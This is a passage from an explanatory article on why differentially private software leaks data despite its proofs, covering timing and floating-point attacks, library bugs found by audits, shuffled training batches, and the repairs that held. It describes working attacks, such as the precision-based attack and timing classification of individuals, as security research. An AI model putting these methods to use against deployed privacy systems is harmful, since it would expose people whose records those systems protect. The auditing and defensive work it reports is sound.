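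Ratliff and Vadhan (2024) point out in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* that the standard definition also assumes, without stating it, that a program's output depends only on the data and the coin flips. A real program's output can also depend on its environment, such as what an earlier program left in memory, and then the theorems on composition and post-processing fail. Suppose one program copies Alice's record into memory and publishes nothing, and a second program, which never opens the table, prints whatever it finds in memory. Neither reveals anything when run alone, but running the first and then the second publishes her record.

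### Crashes and special values

Floating-point arithmetic reserves a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero. Databases also use it for missing entries. Every ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so NaN passes a check for values above the upper bound or below the lower bound. Any sum that includes a NaN is NaN, and adding noise does not change that.

Desfontaines reports in *Don't use diffprivlib* that a single NaN in the input makes the median function in IBM's library always return NaN. In a column of test results, NaN might mean that a patient has not yet had the test. A hospital that publishes the median every day could run the program for months without trouble, then publish a NaN on the day such a patient is admitted, revealing the patient's presence to anyone who reads the result.

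The same function returns an answer for a dataset of one 0 and 2,982 ones, but crashes every time if one more 1 is added. The library's mean function works on a table with one record and crashes on an empty table. In each case the two datasets are neighbours, and the crash distinguishes them with certainty. The textbook proof does not cover crashes, because it analyses a mechanism that always returns a number.

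An analyst can also write queries to cause errors. In their attack on CHORUS, Boenisch and colleagues replaced the slow scan with the square root of a negative number. The PostgreSQL database reaches that expression only if the earlier conditions are true, and it then stops and reports an error. Hiding the error message is hard because the system would have to invent a realistic answer and return it after a realistic delay.

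Cebere and colleagues tested how ten implementations handled infinite values and NaN. Seven failed, typically by crashing or returning NaN in the final output. Google's library, which they tested through its clustering program, was the only one that handled these values consistently, either by filtering them out or by raising a controlled error before using any of the privacy budget. Filtering is safer, because an error that appears only when someone's record is malformed also reveals something about that record. Cebere and colleagues acknowledge that the developers probably did not mean to support such inputs, but real tables can contain them.

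### Is the theorem, the definition or the deployment at fault?

None of this disproves the theorem, because the pausing query publishes the same distribution on every dataset, as the mathematics requires. PINQ's download page also warned that the code was not hardened and that nobody should use it "in the wild". One could argue that someone who lets hostile analysts query such a system has ignored a stated condition, much like a seL4 user who relies on its proof to prevent timing leaks.

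The definition leaves open what counts as an output, so it is not really at fault either. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that the finishing time and the decision to answer are outputs too, so the inequality should hold for these and the answer jointly. If S contains pairs of an answer and a time, the pausing query violates the inequality. Ratliff and Vadhan develop definitions of this kind, as does *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025).

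Alice, however, has not read the proof or the download page. If the hospital tells her its system is provably private, she will think nobody can use it to find out her diagnosis. Specialists use the phrase in much the same way. Haeberlen and colleagues call the timing attack "a blatant violation of differential privacy", although the published answers satisfied the inequality. Before Desfontaines complained, IBM invited readers of its library's front page to "build your own differential privacy applications". The maintainers replied that they had never meant the library for production use as it stood, and changed the page to make this clearer. Desfontaines maintains a different library, and discloses this, but anyone can check the crashes by running a line of code.

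For PINQ and Airavat, Alice's complaint seems the stronger argument. Their designers built them to answer queries from people whom the data owner does not trust, and anyone who sends a query can time the answer. Premise 5 was therefore false in the systems' intended use. Outsiders normally cannot time the computation when a statistical office publishes one table a year. A claim based on the theorem has to state what the observer can see, because the same claim can be honest in one of these settings and misleading in the other.

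That defence does not work for shared variables or NaN, because the published result itself violates the inequality. A warning about side channels would not have covered those cases.

### What an attacker needs

| Leak | What the attacker needs | Can it affect a table published once? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The published number to its last digit, knowledge of how the program draws noise, and candidate answers | Yes |
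| NaN in the data | The published result | Yes |
| Crash on one dataset | A way to see that the program failed | Yes, if the failure becomes known |
| Slow query | Permission to submit queries, and a clock | No |
| Slow noise sampler | Timing to within microseconds, and earlier runs for comparison | Only if the attacker can time the program |
| Shared variable | Permission to submit code | No |
| Budget or refusal | Permission to submit code, and sight of the remaining budget or the refusal | No |
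| Database error | Permission to submit queries, and sight of the error | No |

Desfontaines considers floating-point flaws worse than timing leaks because they can cause harm even when the attacker cannot influence the data and the person writing the code is trustworthy. NaN values can also cause harm under those conditions.

Timing attacks also differ greatly in difficulty. Boenisch and colleagues attacked Diffix, a commercial anonymization system that does not use differential privacy, over the internet. Responses averaged 202 milliseconds when a person was absent from the database and 229 when the person was present. With 100 queries per person, they classified 200 people without an error in about 100 minutes. The noise sampler in Google's library takes only about 40 microseconds, so an attacker would more likely have to share the machine, for instance in a rented data centre. Jin and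 colleagues mention newer techniques that reduce the uncertainty of timing over a network, but ran their own tests locally.

There appears to be no public record of anyone maliciously using these channels against a deployed system. The most direct evidence concerns CHORUS and Diffix, which both handled real user data while they were vulnerable. Boenisch and colleagues think it "very unlikely" that anyone exploited the flaws. The analysts were employees of the companies responsible for the data, and each would have had to discover the flaw independently. Aircloak, the company that sold Diffix, had at most a few dozen analysts and logged every query. The assessment rests on these circumstances, not on a search for abuse, and one of the paper's authors co-founded Aircloak.

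The absence of known attacks is only mildly reassuring. Few organisations have let strangers query private data through such systems, so attackers have had few targets. Attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because a deliberately slow query can look like an ordinary slow query in a log, and reading a published NaN leaves no trace.

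## What goes wrong in the code around the proven mechanism?

Even a line-by-line translation of an algorithm into code can leak data through rounding or running time, but many leaks happen simply because the code departs from the algorithm. Besides the noise function, a private statistic needs code to cap the values, compute the true answer, work out the sensitivity, choose the noise scale and deduct from the privacy budget. A mistake in any of these steps can void the guarantee, even if the noise function is correct.

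Cebere and colleagues attribute most privacy violations in practice to the code around the proven mechanism. They base this on an audit of 12 open-source libraries using a purpose-built tool.

### Record and replay

Suppose a tester wants to check a program that publishes noisy statistics about a hospital. Running it once with Alice in the table and once without her reveals little, because fresh noise makes any two runs differ. The tester could run it thousands of times and compare the distributions, but that is slow, and a difference would show only that something is wrong, not where.

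The tool runs the program twice and compares what happens inside it. In the first run, it records every call to a mechanism: the kind of mechanism, its parameters, the exact number before noise is added, the noisy output and the state of the random number generator. In the second run, on a neighbouring dataset, it intercepts the same calls and records the new exact numbers. It then returns the outputs from the first run instead of drawing new noise, and resets the random number generator to its recorded state.

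In a correct program, the code outside the mechanisms depends on the data only through the mechanisms' outputs. Both runs now use the same outputs and the same randomness everywhere else, so this code should behave identically. If the second run skips a mechanism, uses a different noise scale or computes a different value for a variable that the tester has marked as public, private data has reached code that should not have it. The numbers to which the mechanisms add noise may differ, but by no more than the declared sensitivity.

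In an example from the paper, a program doubles a count before adding noise but declares a sensitivity of 1. The noise function receives 6 for a table of three records and 8 for a table of four. The difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity, and the tool reports the call that caused the problem. Two runs are enough to find this bug, so developers can repeat the check after every change to their code.

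This method assumes the noise functions themselves are correct. For functions that nobody has vetted, Cebere and colleagues add a slower test. It runs each function many times on its two recorded inputs, trains a classifier to tell the outputs apart and estimates the privacy loss from the classifier's success.

### Four bugs

SmartNoise, a platform from Microsoft and the OpenDP project, can publish a private covariance matrix, which describes how pairs of columns vary together. Its code caps the values, fills in missing ones and stores the result as "newdata". The next step should use "newdata" but uses "data", the original table. The code still calculates the sensitivity as if the values were capped. With a cap of 10, the product of two values is at most 100, but an uncapped record with 1,000 in both columns contributes a product of a million. The true sensitivity has no limit, so premise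 3 fails. If every value already lies within the caps and none is missing, the bug doesn't change the result, so an ordinary test on tidy data would miss it.

Synthcity, a framework for generating synthetic data, includes an algorithm called PrivBayes. This works out which columns of a table depend on which others, and then draws artificial records with similar patterns. The code sets the scale of its Laplace noise to

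2 · (d − K) / (n · ε),

where d is the number of columns, n the number of records and K the number of columns that any one column may depend on. With five columns, 1,000 records, ε = 1 and K = 2, the scale is 0.006. With K = 5 it is zero, so the program adds no noise at all and uses the true values. In the Laplace theorem, a scale of zero corresponds to an infinite ε, but the program goes on reporting the ε that the user asked for.

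The synthetic-data engine of the company MOSTLY AI can undercount its privacy loss. For a column of numbers, it uses one mechanism to estimate the range and another to find the values that are not rare. Each mechanism uses ε, but the program counts ε only once. When a column triggers both, as a column with few distinct values can, the true total is 2ε. At ε = 1, the probability of an output can then change by a factor of 7.4 instead of 2.7. Reviewing either mechanism alone would not reveal the error, because the error is in the total.

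Opacus, a library for private model training, divides the noisy sum of each batch's gradients by an expected batch size, which it calculates from the number of records in the dataset. When neighbouring datasets differ by one added or removed record, the number of records is private. Suppose 100 records make 10 batches, so the expected batch size is 10. Adding Alice's record makes 101 records and 11 batches, and 101/11 rounds down to 9. Dividing every noisy sum by 9 instead of 10 makes the noise in each update about 11% larger. An observer with enough noisy numbers can measure that difference. The privacy loss shrinks as the dataset grows, so Cebere and colleagues count this as a violation for small datasets. Cebere had reported a similar problem to the library's developers in 2022.

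Some of the other bugs came from a single wrong word. To get a sensitivity for linear regression, IBM's diffprivlib should square the larger of the absolute values of a column's lower and upper bounds. The code compares the lower bound with itself, so for a column that runs from 0 to 100, it computes a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000.

Other code reads supposedly public facts from the private table. The logistic regression in diffprivlib takes its list of possible classes from the data, so a single patient with a rare diagnosis adds a class to the model. The library dpmm similarly takes the largest value in each column from the data.

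### Two meanings of "neighbouring"

Whether the Opacus code is wrong depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. If neighbours differ by replacing one record, both have the same number of records, that number is public, and dividing by it is harmless. But the privacy analysis that Opacus uses assumes that neighbours differ by adding or removing one record, so the code and the analysis use different definitions.

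The choice also affects sensitivity. If a program caps values between −C and C, adding or removing a record changes their sum by at most C, while replacing one can change it by 2C. JAM, a synthetic-data algorithm in the library Private-PGM, uses replacement. Replacing a record can lower one count in a table by 1 and raise another by 1, for a total change of 2. JAM scores its options by subtracting one error from another. Each error can change by 2, and the two can change in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code correctly used 4, but the library's code used a smaller number. Someone seems to have introduced the mistake when moving the algorithm into the library.

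Cebere and colleagues say that unclear neighbour definitions repeatedly cause problems, because a user can combine two mechanisms that are each correct under a different definition. They recommend that libraries make the definition an explicit part of the privacy accounting. Google's accounting library already requires users to choose one.

### What the count does and does not measure

The paper's abstract reports 13 violations in the 12 libraries, but its results table lists 12, in eight libraries. In six of the listed violations, private data influenced code that should have been independent of it. Three others are wrong sensitivities, and the last three are errors in noise or accounting.

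One of the 12 leaked nothing. SmartNoise SQL, a tool for database queries, has an "odometer" that tracks how much of the privacy budget the queries have used. Adding up the losses usually overstates the total, and a more refined theorem gives a smaller bound that contains the logarithm of 1/δ. The code left out the logarithm and used 1/δ itself. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6), the affected term should be about 5, but the code arrives at about 1,400. The odometer therefore uses a more cautious bound instead, and users lose accuracy or run out of budget too early. The testing tool caught the error because it estimated a loss far below the one the odometer reported.

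The tool found no violations in JAX-Privacy, PipelineDP, OpenDP or Google's library. However, it tested only two synthetic-data algorithms for OpenDP and one clustering algorithm for Google's library.

Cebere and colleagues also stopped auditing each implementation at the first bug, though they list two each for Synthcity's PrivBayes and MOSTLY AI's engine. Their bug total is therefore a minimum and can't be used to rank the libraries. They left out software that spreads its work over many machines, because the tool cannot yet control the randomness there. This excluded Tumult Analytics, one of two frameworks they recommend as safer. Desfontaines, a co-author of the audit, helped develop it.

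The audit is weaker evidence that surrounding code causes *most* violations. Record-and-replay, which found most of the bugs, assumes that the noise functions are correct, so it could find only errors outside them. The audit does show that such errors are common, since a small team using small artificial tables found them in two-thirds of the libraries it tried.

### What a successful attack proves

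Auditors can also treat a program as a black box and attack it, because a test that detects Alice's record better than ε allows disproves the claim. Let p₁ be the probability that the test answers yes when her record is in the data, and p₀ the probability that it answers yes when her record is absent. The definition then implies

ε ≥ ln((p₁ − δ) / p₀).

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) applied this to the published code for backpropagation clipping, a new training method. Its designers reported a model that recognised 98.9% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^(−5), which appeared to beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

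The auditors took the standard set of 60,000 training images and made a neighbouring dataset by adding one more, a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models on each dataset. Models tend to make smaller errors on images they have trained on, so the auditors guessed that a model had trained on the odd image whenever its error on that image fell below a threshold. They made this guess for 4,922 models trained with the image and 174 trained without it. If ε had been 0.21, as claimed, 174 false alarms would have allowed only about 216 correct detections. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the results imply that ε is above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

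The cause was a miscalculated sensitivity. The method limits each example's influence by capping the quantities from which it computes that example's gradient. But the code averaged over the batch before applying the cap, so a single example's contribution could still reach the full cap of 0.01. The programmers assumed that the averaging came afterwards and divided the sensitivity by the batch size of 4,096, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The method's designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

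The auditors could explain the bug only by reading the code. Record-and-replay would have pointed to the faulty call, but it needs access to the program's internals, while the attack needed only the finished models. The attack also took 50 hours on eight graphics processors, though the auditors estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence.

A failed attack would not have shown that the method was private, because the guarantee covers every possible image and Tramèr and colleagues tried only 25. They kept the most revealing one and discarded the models used to choose it, so that the selection would not distort the result.

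The number of runs also limits what an attack can show. Suppose a test makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs on each dataset. At 95% confidence, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit would show only that ε is at least about 5.8. That would be true even if the program published Alice's record every time. If the program publishes her record only once in 10,000 runs, an audit of 1,000 runs will probably miss it.

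Record-and-replay has a similar weakness. It checks only the datasets and program paths that the tester tries, and the tester has to decide by hand which variables to mark as public. Cebere and colleagues state that a clean result does not prove correctness.

### Batches that the proof does not describe

Unlike the Laplace proof, the proof for private training requires the program to pick every batch by independent random sampling. Each example must have the same small chance of entering each batch, regardless of which other examples are picked or what was in earlier batches. An observer who sees a noisy gradient then can't be sure whether Alice's example was in the batch. This uncertainty lets the program add much less noise for the same ε.

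Most programs instead shuffle the dataset, cut it into batches of equal size and go through them in order, because independent sampling needs random access to the whole dataset and produces batches of varying size, which slow down modern hardware. The 2016 paper that introduced the training method described shuffling as the practice, then added, "For ease of analysis, however, we assume" independent sampling. Many later papers also shuffled the data while using the analysis for independent sampling.

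Shuffling gives an observer more information about Alice than independent sampling does. It places her in exactly one batch per pass through the data, whereas with independent sampling she has a 37% chance of being in none. Equal batch sizes also make it easier to locate her. If every batch holds ten examples, a batch that contains ten other people cannot include her. Suppose every other example contributes −1 to a sum and hers contributes +1. Before noise is added, each batch without her adds up to exactly −10, and hers adds up to −8.

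*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how ε differs between independent sampling and shuffling in a simplified version of private training, with 10,000 batches and δ = 10^(−6). When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, relative to the cap on each example, ε is below 1.96 with independent sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Shuffling therefore raises the permitted change in an output's probability from a factor of about 7 to about 60,000. At this noise level, it is barely better than never changing the order of the data. Raising the standard deviation to 1.3 lowers both values but leaves a gap, with ε below 0.031 for independent sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

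*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this affected published models by auditing 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image paper stated that training used shuffling but reported ε for independent sampling. The language paper did not mention shuffling, but its code used a standard data loader that shuffles. In two-thirds of the combinations, the measured ε was substantially larger than the analysis gave. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset.

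| Training data | Reported ε | ε shown by the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs of places) | 7.53 | at least 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 6.24 | at least 6.39 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | at least 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 3.00 | at least 10.60 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | at least 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | at least 11.08 |

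These figures come from a simplified mechanism run with the published settings, not from the published models. They also assume an attacker who supplies every gradient in the dataset, and real training with such gradients would produce a useless model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also trained small networks and gave the attacker less power. When the claimed ε was 1.0, an attacker who controlled one gradient in each batch still demonstrated an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An attacker who controlled only the target's own gradient never demonstrated an ε above the claimed value.

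The reported guarantees are false as stated, because differential privacy must hold against the strongest attacker and for every dataset. The audit is much weaker evidence that anyone could identify a person in these models' training data.

Some programs also shuffle incorrectly, forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order, so each batch always contains the same neighbouring records from the file. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code for non-private training and found this mistake in 290 files, against about 10,800 that shuffled before forming batches. When they built it into private training with a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit showed an ε of at least 1.

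Comparing the two sampling schemes also needs to use the same definition of neighbouring datasets for both, or part of the measured gap could come from the definitions and not from the shuffling. The standard analysis of independent sampling adds or removes a record, but a program that needs batches of equal size can't simply accept an extra record. Both teams therefore replaced the record with a blank one that contributes nothing.

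Developers can close the gap by using the independent sampling that the proof assumes. Opacus offers it as an option, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) showed how to do it for large datasets with massively parallel computation. Developers can also keep shuffling and report the ε for a fixed order. This is a valid upper bound because shuffling never makes privacy worse, but it can be very large. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) gives an example with little noise and batches of 128, in which the lower bound on ε for shuffling is already 19.5 after a single pass through the data, and the fixed-order ε is within 0.01 of that.

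More recent work changes both the program and the proof by using "random allocation", which assigns each example to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps, independently of the other examples. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) calls this a tractable stand-in for reshuffling. According to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026), it balances privacy and accuracy better than independent sampling in private training.

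### The random number generator

Every proof discussed so far assumes that the noise is truly random, and premise 4 requires that the observer cannot predict it. Programs get their randomness from a generator, which is part of the trusted computing base. The developers who use the generator normally did not write it and do not check it.

Record-and-replay works because an ordinary random number generator is a deterministic program. Anyone who knows its internal state, including an attacker, can reproduce all the noise that follows. Cebere and colleagues say that the vast majority of privacy libraries rely on standard generators whose state a program can save and restore. Developers like this feature because it makes experiments repeatable. But if a hospital publishes its code with a fixed seed, a reader can regenerate the noise and subtract it from the published count.

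Even a secret seed can expose patients if it is reused. Suppose the hospital restarts the program every week with the same secret seed, so the program adds the same noise each time. If the published count is 103.2 one week and 104.2 the next, subtracting one from the other cancels the noise and shows that the true count rose by exactly 1. Anyone who knows that Alice was the only new patient that week then learns her diagnosis.

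Neither kind of audit is likely to reveal the problem. Predictable noise can have the right distribution, so a statistical test run without the seed finds nothing unusual. Record-and-replay controls the generator itself and does not check whether an outsider could predict it. It also cannot audit a program that takes its randomness from special hardware or the operating system's random source, unless the tester substitutes a generator whose state the tool can restore. The test then covers the rest of the program but not the source of randomness the program will use in operation.

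A cryptographic generator like the one the US Census Bureau chose reduces this risk, but the privacy guarantee then depends on the cryptography, the secrecy of the seed and the code that handles the seed.

An implementer could also plant such flaws on purpose. *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) shows that a program with such a flaw can pass black-box audits.

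## Which repairs held, and why?

When a program leaks more than its proof allows, its developers can block the attack that exposed the leak, or they can replace the idealized model with a more accurate one and prove a new theorem about it. For leaks caused by rounding and timing, repairs based on a new theorem have tended to hold, while those that only blocked an attack have tended to fail. There are few cases, though, and some don't fit this pattern.

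### Noise that is hard to reverse

In Mironov's 2012 attack, the attacker reverses the noise generator by computing, for each candidate answer, which random number u would have led to the published number. In *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021), Holohan and Braghin tried to make this calculation computationally impractical.

They build each noise value from several random numbers instead of one. The version in IBM's diffprivlib uses four numbers between 0 and 1:

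ln(1 − u₁) · cos(πu₂) + ln(1 − u₃) · cos(πu₄).

Over the real numbers, this has exactly a Laplace distribution. To reverse it, an attacker has to guess three of the four numbers and solve for the last. Each number has 2^53 possible values, so the search takes about 2^159 attempts.

Holohan and Braghin assumed that attackers can read the source code, so their defence does not depend on keeping it secret. Like the Census Bureau's cryptographic generator, the defence relies on limits to what an attacker can compute. But the revised theorem for such generators covers every attacker with limited computing power, while Holohan and Braghin considered only attackers who try to reverse the noise. IBM adopted the method in version 0.5.0 of its differential privacy library, and the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of differential-privacy-library* describe the noise as "securely sampled".

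### The last binary digits

Three months after the paper appeared, Desfontaines broke the method without reversing anything. The attack exploits the weakness seen on the three-digit computer, where only a count of 0 could produce 0.0843.

For 64-bit numbers, Haney and colleagues prove that adding anything to x gives a multiple of half the gap between x and the next floating-point number. The gap just above 1 is 2^(−52), so adding noise to a count of 1 always gives a multiple of 2^(−53). Adding noise to a count of 0 gives the noise itself, which is often not a multiple of 2^(−53) when it is smaller than ½. If the published number is not a multiple of 2^(−53), the count was not 1, and the attacker learns this from one check instead of 2^159 guesses.

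This *precision-based attack* also worked on OpenDP and SmartNoise Core, whose developers had used a high-precision arithmetic library to generate noise with no missing values. This made premise 1 true, but the programs still rounded the sum of the noise and the true answer, so premise 2 remained false.

Both libraries warned users and made them switch on a setting before they could add floating-point noise. Haney and colleagues found that SmartNoise SQL, which builds on these libraries, switched the setting on by default without a warning. In SmartNoise Core, the function for medians and other quantiles had the same flaw but did not require the setting. The function privately picks an interval between two data values and returns a random point in it. The number of digits in that point depends on where the interval starts, which is private data.

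### diffprivlib since 2021

Desfontaines reports in *Tiny bits matter* that he told the diffprivlib team about the flaw on 1 November 2021 and that they acknowledged it a week later. More than three years later, he found the vulnerable code still in place. The documentation still presented the method as protection against reconstruction attacks, and the developers of another tool had copied it. The maintainers replied by pointing to their own 2024 paper, which they expected to implement in the library.

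In June 2026, IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.mechanisms.laplace* still contained the four-number formula, with the same description. IBM now states on the download page for version 0.6.6, *Diffprivlib v0.6*, that the public release is for "research and education purposes only". So in the four and a half years after the disclosure, IBM narrowed its claim about the library but does not appear to have repaired the Laplace noise.

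### Snapping

Mironov's 2012 paper contained a repair as well as the attack. His *snapping mechanism* rounds the published number so coarsely that the revealing digits disappear. For a query with sensitivity 1, it works as follows:

1. Cap the true answer so that it lies between −B and B, where the operator chooses B.
2. Draw u from all the floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, giving each a probability proportional to the gap next to it.
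3. Compute ln u, correctly rounded to the last digit. Multiply it by λ and a random sign, and add the result to the capped answer.
4. Round the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ.
5. Cap the result between −B and B again.

The possible outputs are now the same for every dataset. Each output corresponds to an interval of noisy sums about as wide as the noise scale. The errors in step 3 move the ends of that interval only slightly, so they change the output's probability by a small percentage, which the definition allows. Susag and Hsu give Mironov's bound on the privacy loss as ε + 2^(−49) · B · ε. With ε = 1 and B = 1,000,000, the extra loss is at most about two billionths.

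The published numbers are coarse. At ε = 0.1, the scale λ is 10 and Λ is 16, so the hospital could publish a count of 96 or 112 but nothing in between. Haney and colleagues say library developers have tended to avoid the published repairs because some are complex, do not extend to other mechanisms or reduce accuracy too much. This helps explain why developers kept inventing their own repairs.

diffprivlib added snapping in version 0.5.2, about ten years after Mironov's paper. The theorem needs a correctly rounded logarithm, which the library took from a package called crlibm. That package was hard to install on Windows, so IBM made it optional. IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.mechanisms.snapping* shows that if the package is missing, the program uses an ordinary logarithm and gives no warning when it runs. The documentation does recommend installing crlibm, but a user who overlooks this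 may choose the mechanism for its proof and then run a program that does not meet the proof's premises.

### Interval refining

Haney and colleagues proposed a more general repair, *interval refining*. The program narrows the interval containing the ideal noisy answer until every value in it rounds to the same result. This replaces computing noise and adding it to the answer.

Suppose the true count is 100, ε is 1 and the program rounds to the nearest whole number. (The real program rounds up to the next 64-bit floating-point number.) The program in this example starts with the interval from 0 to 1, which holds all possible values of u, and tosses a coin to choose one half. If the toss leaves 0.5 to 1, the noisy answer is at least 100. A second toss might leave 0.5 to 0.75, which corresponds to noisy answers from 100 to 100.69. Some of these round to 100 and others to 101, so the program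 tosses again. If the third toss leaves 0.5 to 0.625, the noisy answer is between 100 and 100.29. All values in that range round to 100, so the program publishes 100.

The published number has the same distribution as an ideal Laplace answer after rounding. Rounding is post-processing, so the original theorem applies with the same ε.

The ends of these ranges involve logarithms, which a computer cannot store exactly, so the program uses a library called Arb that returns an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value. If the interval is wider than necessary, the program only has to toss more coins. Arb and the source of random bits are part of the trusted computing base.

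In a simulation of 20 million draws, with 63 tosses per round, 98% finished after one round and none needed more than two. Haney and colleagues left a careful analysis of the running time to future work. They also warn that the proofs of some larger algorithms rely on properties of ideal noise that rounded noise may lack.

### Exact discrete sampling

Developers can also replace continuous noise with a random whole number k, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). For true counts of 100 and 101, the same output requires noise values whose sizes differ by at most 1, so the output's probabilities under the two counts differ by a factor of at most e^ε. The proof for the Laplace mechanism still works, with sums in place of integrals. Premise 2 also becomes true, because computers add whole numbers exactly unless the total overflows.

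The program also has to draw this noise exactly, although e^(−ε) is irrational. One method needs only coins with rational probabilities. For ε = 1, the program tosses coins that land heads with probability 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and stops at the first tails. The first tails comes on the third toss with probability 1/3, on the fifth with probability 1/30 and on the seventh with probability 1/840. The probabilities for all the odd-numbered tosses add up to exactly 1/e. The program can simulate a coin that lands heads with probability 1/e, without computing e, by counting the result as heads whenever the first tails comes on an odd-numbered toss.

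Google's library already used discrete noise when Haney and colleagues tested their attack, and it was not vulnerable. They list three drawbacks of Google's approach: developers must fix a grid in advance, the guarantee includes a small δ, and the method does not extend easily to other mechanisms. OpenDP rebuilt its Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms around discrete sampling in version 0.5.

### A repair that opened a timing channel

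Exact sampling fixed the rounding problem but created the leak through running time that Jin and colleagues found. The old method computes one logarithm whatever the size of the noise, so premise 5 had been roughly true for the noise generator until the new samplers made it false. The new theorem was correct, but it covered only the published number and not the running time.

Kerschbaum and colleagues repaired this with a sampler that takes a fixed number of steps per draw after an initial set-up. It limits the noise to a finite range and looks up rounded probabilities in a table. The resulting distribution is approximate, so some outputs might be possible on one dataset but not on its neighbour. The mechanism therefore occasionally publishes a uniformly random number from the permitted range, which makes every output possible on every dataset.

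A slower fixed-time sampler had existed since 2019, two years before the timing attack.

### Putting running time into the definition

Ratliff and Vadhan show how whole programs can satisfy a privacy definition that covers the running time as well as the answer. They first calculate the most that one person's record can change the running time, just as sensitivity measures the most it can change the answer. The program then adds a random delay, scaled to that limit, before it publishes the answer.

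A delay cannot be negative, so hiding the running time with random delays requires the looser definition of differential privacy, with δ. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps without Alice and 1,010 with her. An answer after 1,005 steps then proves that she is absent, so δ must be at least the probability of a delay under 10 steps. Making every run last as long as the slowest possible one is the alternative, but it requires a public limit on the size of the table and makes every query slow.

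*Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* shows how the strict definition limits a program's accuracy when the table can be any size and its size is private. A program usually finishes quickly on an empty table. Each added record can lower the probability of finishing that quickly by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability never reaches zero. The program must therefore sometimes stop almost at once, even on a table with a million records. In those runs it can only return an answer from a short list that is the same for every table, so the answer is useless for most tables.

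The theorem's conclusion about how often useless answers must occur depends on a detail of the idealized machine that few users would think to check. If the machine can only toss coins, the probability of a useless answer can be small but cannot shrink towards zero as the table grows. The probability can shrink towards zero if the machine knows the length of the table and can draw a random number up to that length in one step.

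This repair has so far held only in theory, because its theorems measure time by counting instructions, and instructions on a real processor take different amounts of time. Ratliff and Vadhan added their method to OpenDP as a demonstration and state that it gives no guarantee against someone with a physical clock. They think real guarantees are feasible, because the method needs only an upper limit on how much one person's data can change the running time.

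### Machine-checked samplers

Both the new theorems and the code that implements them can contain mistakes. *SampCert* is a set of noise samplers written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) reports proofs that the samplers produce exactly the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions. Because the proofs would expose a mistake, the developers could optimize the code aggressively, and their Gaussian sampler runs faster than an earlier unverified implementation.

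The proofs apply to the samplers as written in Lean. Users still have to trust the step that extracts runnable code, the compiler or interpreter that handles the result, and the source of random bits. The developers kept the extraction step simple to limit the trusted computing base.

The specification also leaves out running time. *Laplace Sampler Implementaion* (de Medeiros and Tristan, 2024), a discussion in the project's public chat, covers two versions of the Laplace sampler with the same output distribution. The project keeps both because their running times differ, depending on the scale of the noise. The two are interchangeable under the specification, but an observer who measures running time might be able to tell them apart.

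Susag and Hsu took the tool that had refuted the Laplace program's privacy guarantee and applied it to C++ code for the snapping mechanism. The tool confirmed the snapping mechanism's guarantee in all nine experiments, which combined three settings of ε and B with three implementations of the logarithm. With ε = 1 and B = 10, for example, it verified a privacy loss of at most 1.06.

The snapping mechanism was verified only in a limited setting. The code again used 16-bit numbers, while real libraries use 64-bit numbers, and all nine experiments compared the same two true answers, 0 and 1. The tool can in principle check all pairs, and Susag and Hsu expect their results to carry over to higher precision, but neither has been shown for snapping.

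The verification itself also has a small gap between model and program, though it is almost certainly harmless. The code that generates u redraws whenever it gets zero, which happens about once in 33 million draws and could in theory repeat forever. To avoid an endless path, the tool's model divides the probability of zero equally among the other values, whereas redrawing would divide it in proportion to their existing probabilities.

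One of the three logarithms was not known to be correctly rounded, but the guarantee still held, which is mildly reassuring about diffprivlib's ordinary logarithm. However, diffprivlib's logarithm doesn't work at higher precision than the rest of the program, and Susag and Hsu suspect that their logarithm passed because it did.

### How long repairs took

In their September 2023 talk *How to Break, Then Fix, Differential Privacy on Finite Computers*, Desfontaines and Haney reviewed five libraries. The table combines their findings with dates from the other sources.

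| Problem | Became known | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding in Laplace noise | 2012 | Snapping, in the same paper |
| Precision-based attack on diffprivlib | November 2021 | Snapping available as an option from 2022; standard Laplace noise unchanged in June 2026 |
| Precision-based attack on OpenDP | December 2021 | Discrete sampling, by September 2023 |
| Precision-based attack on SmartNoise Core | December 2021 | None, because the developers retired the project |
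| Queries whose running time depends on the data | 2011 | General definitions and proofs in 2023 and 2024; no guarantee yet for physical time |
| Noise samplers whose running time depends on the noise | 2021 | Slow fixed-time sampler already available in 2019; faster one in 2025 |

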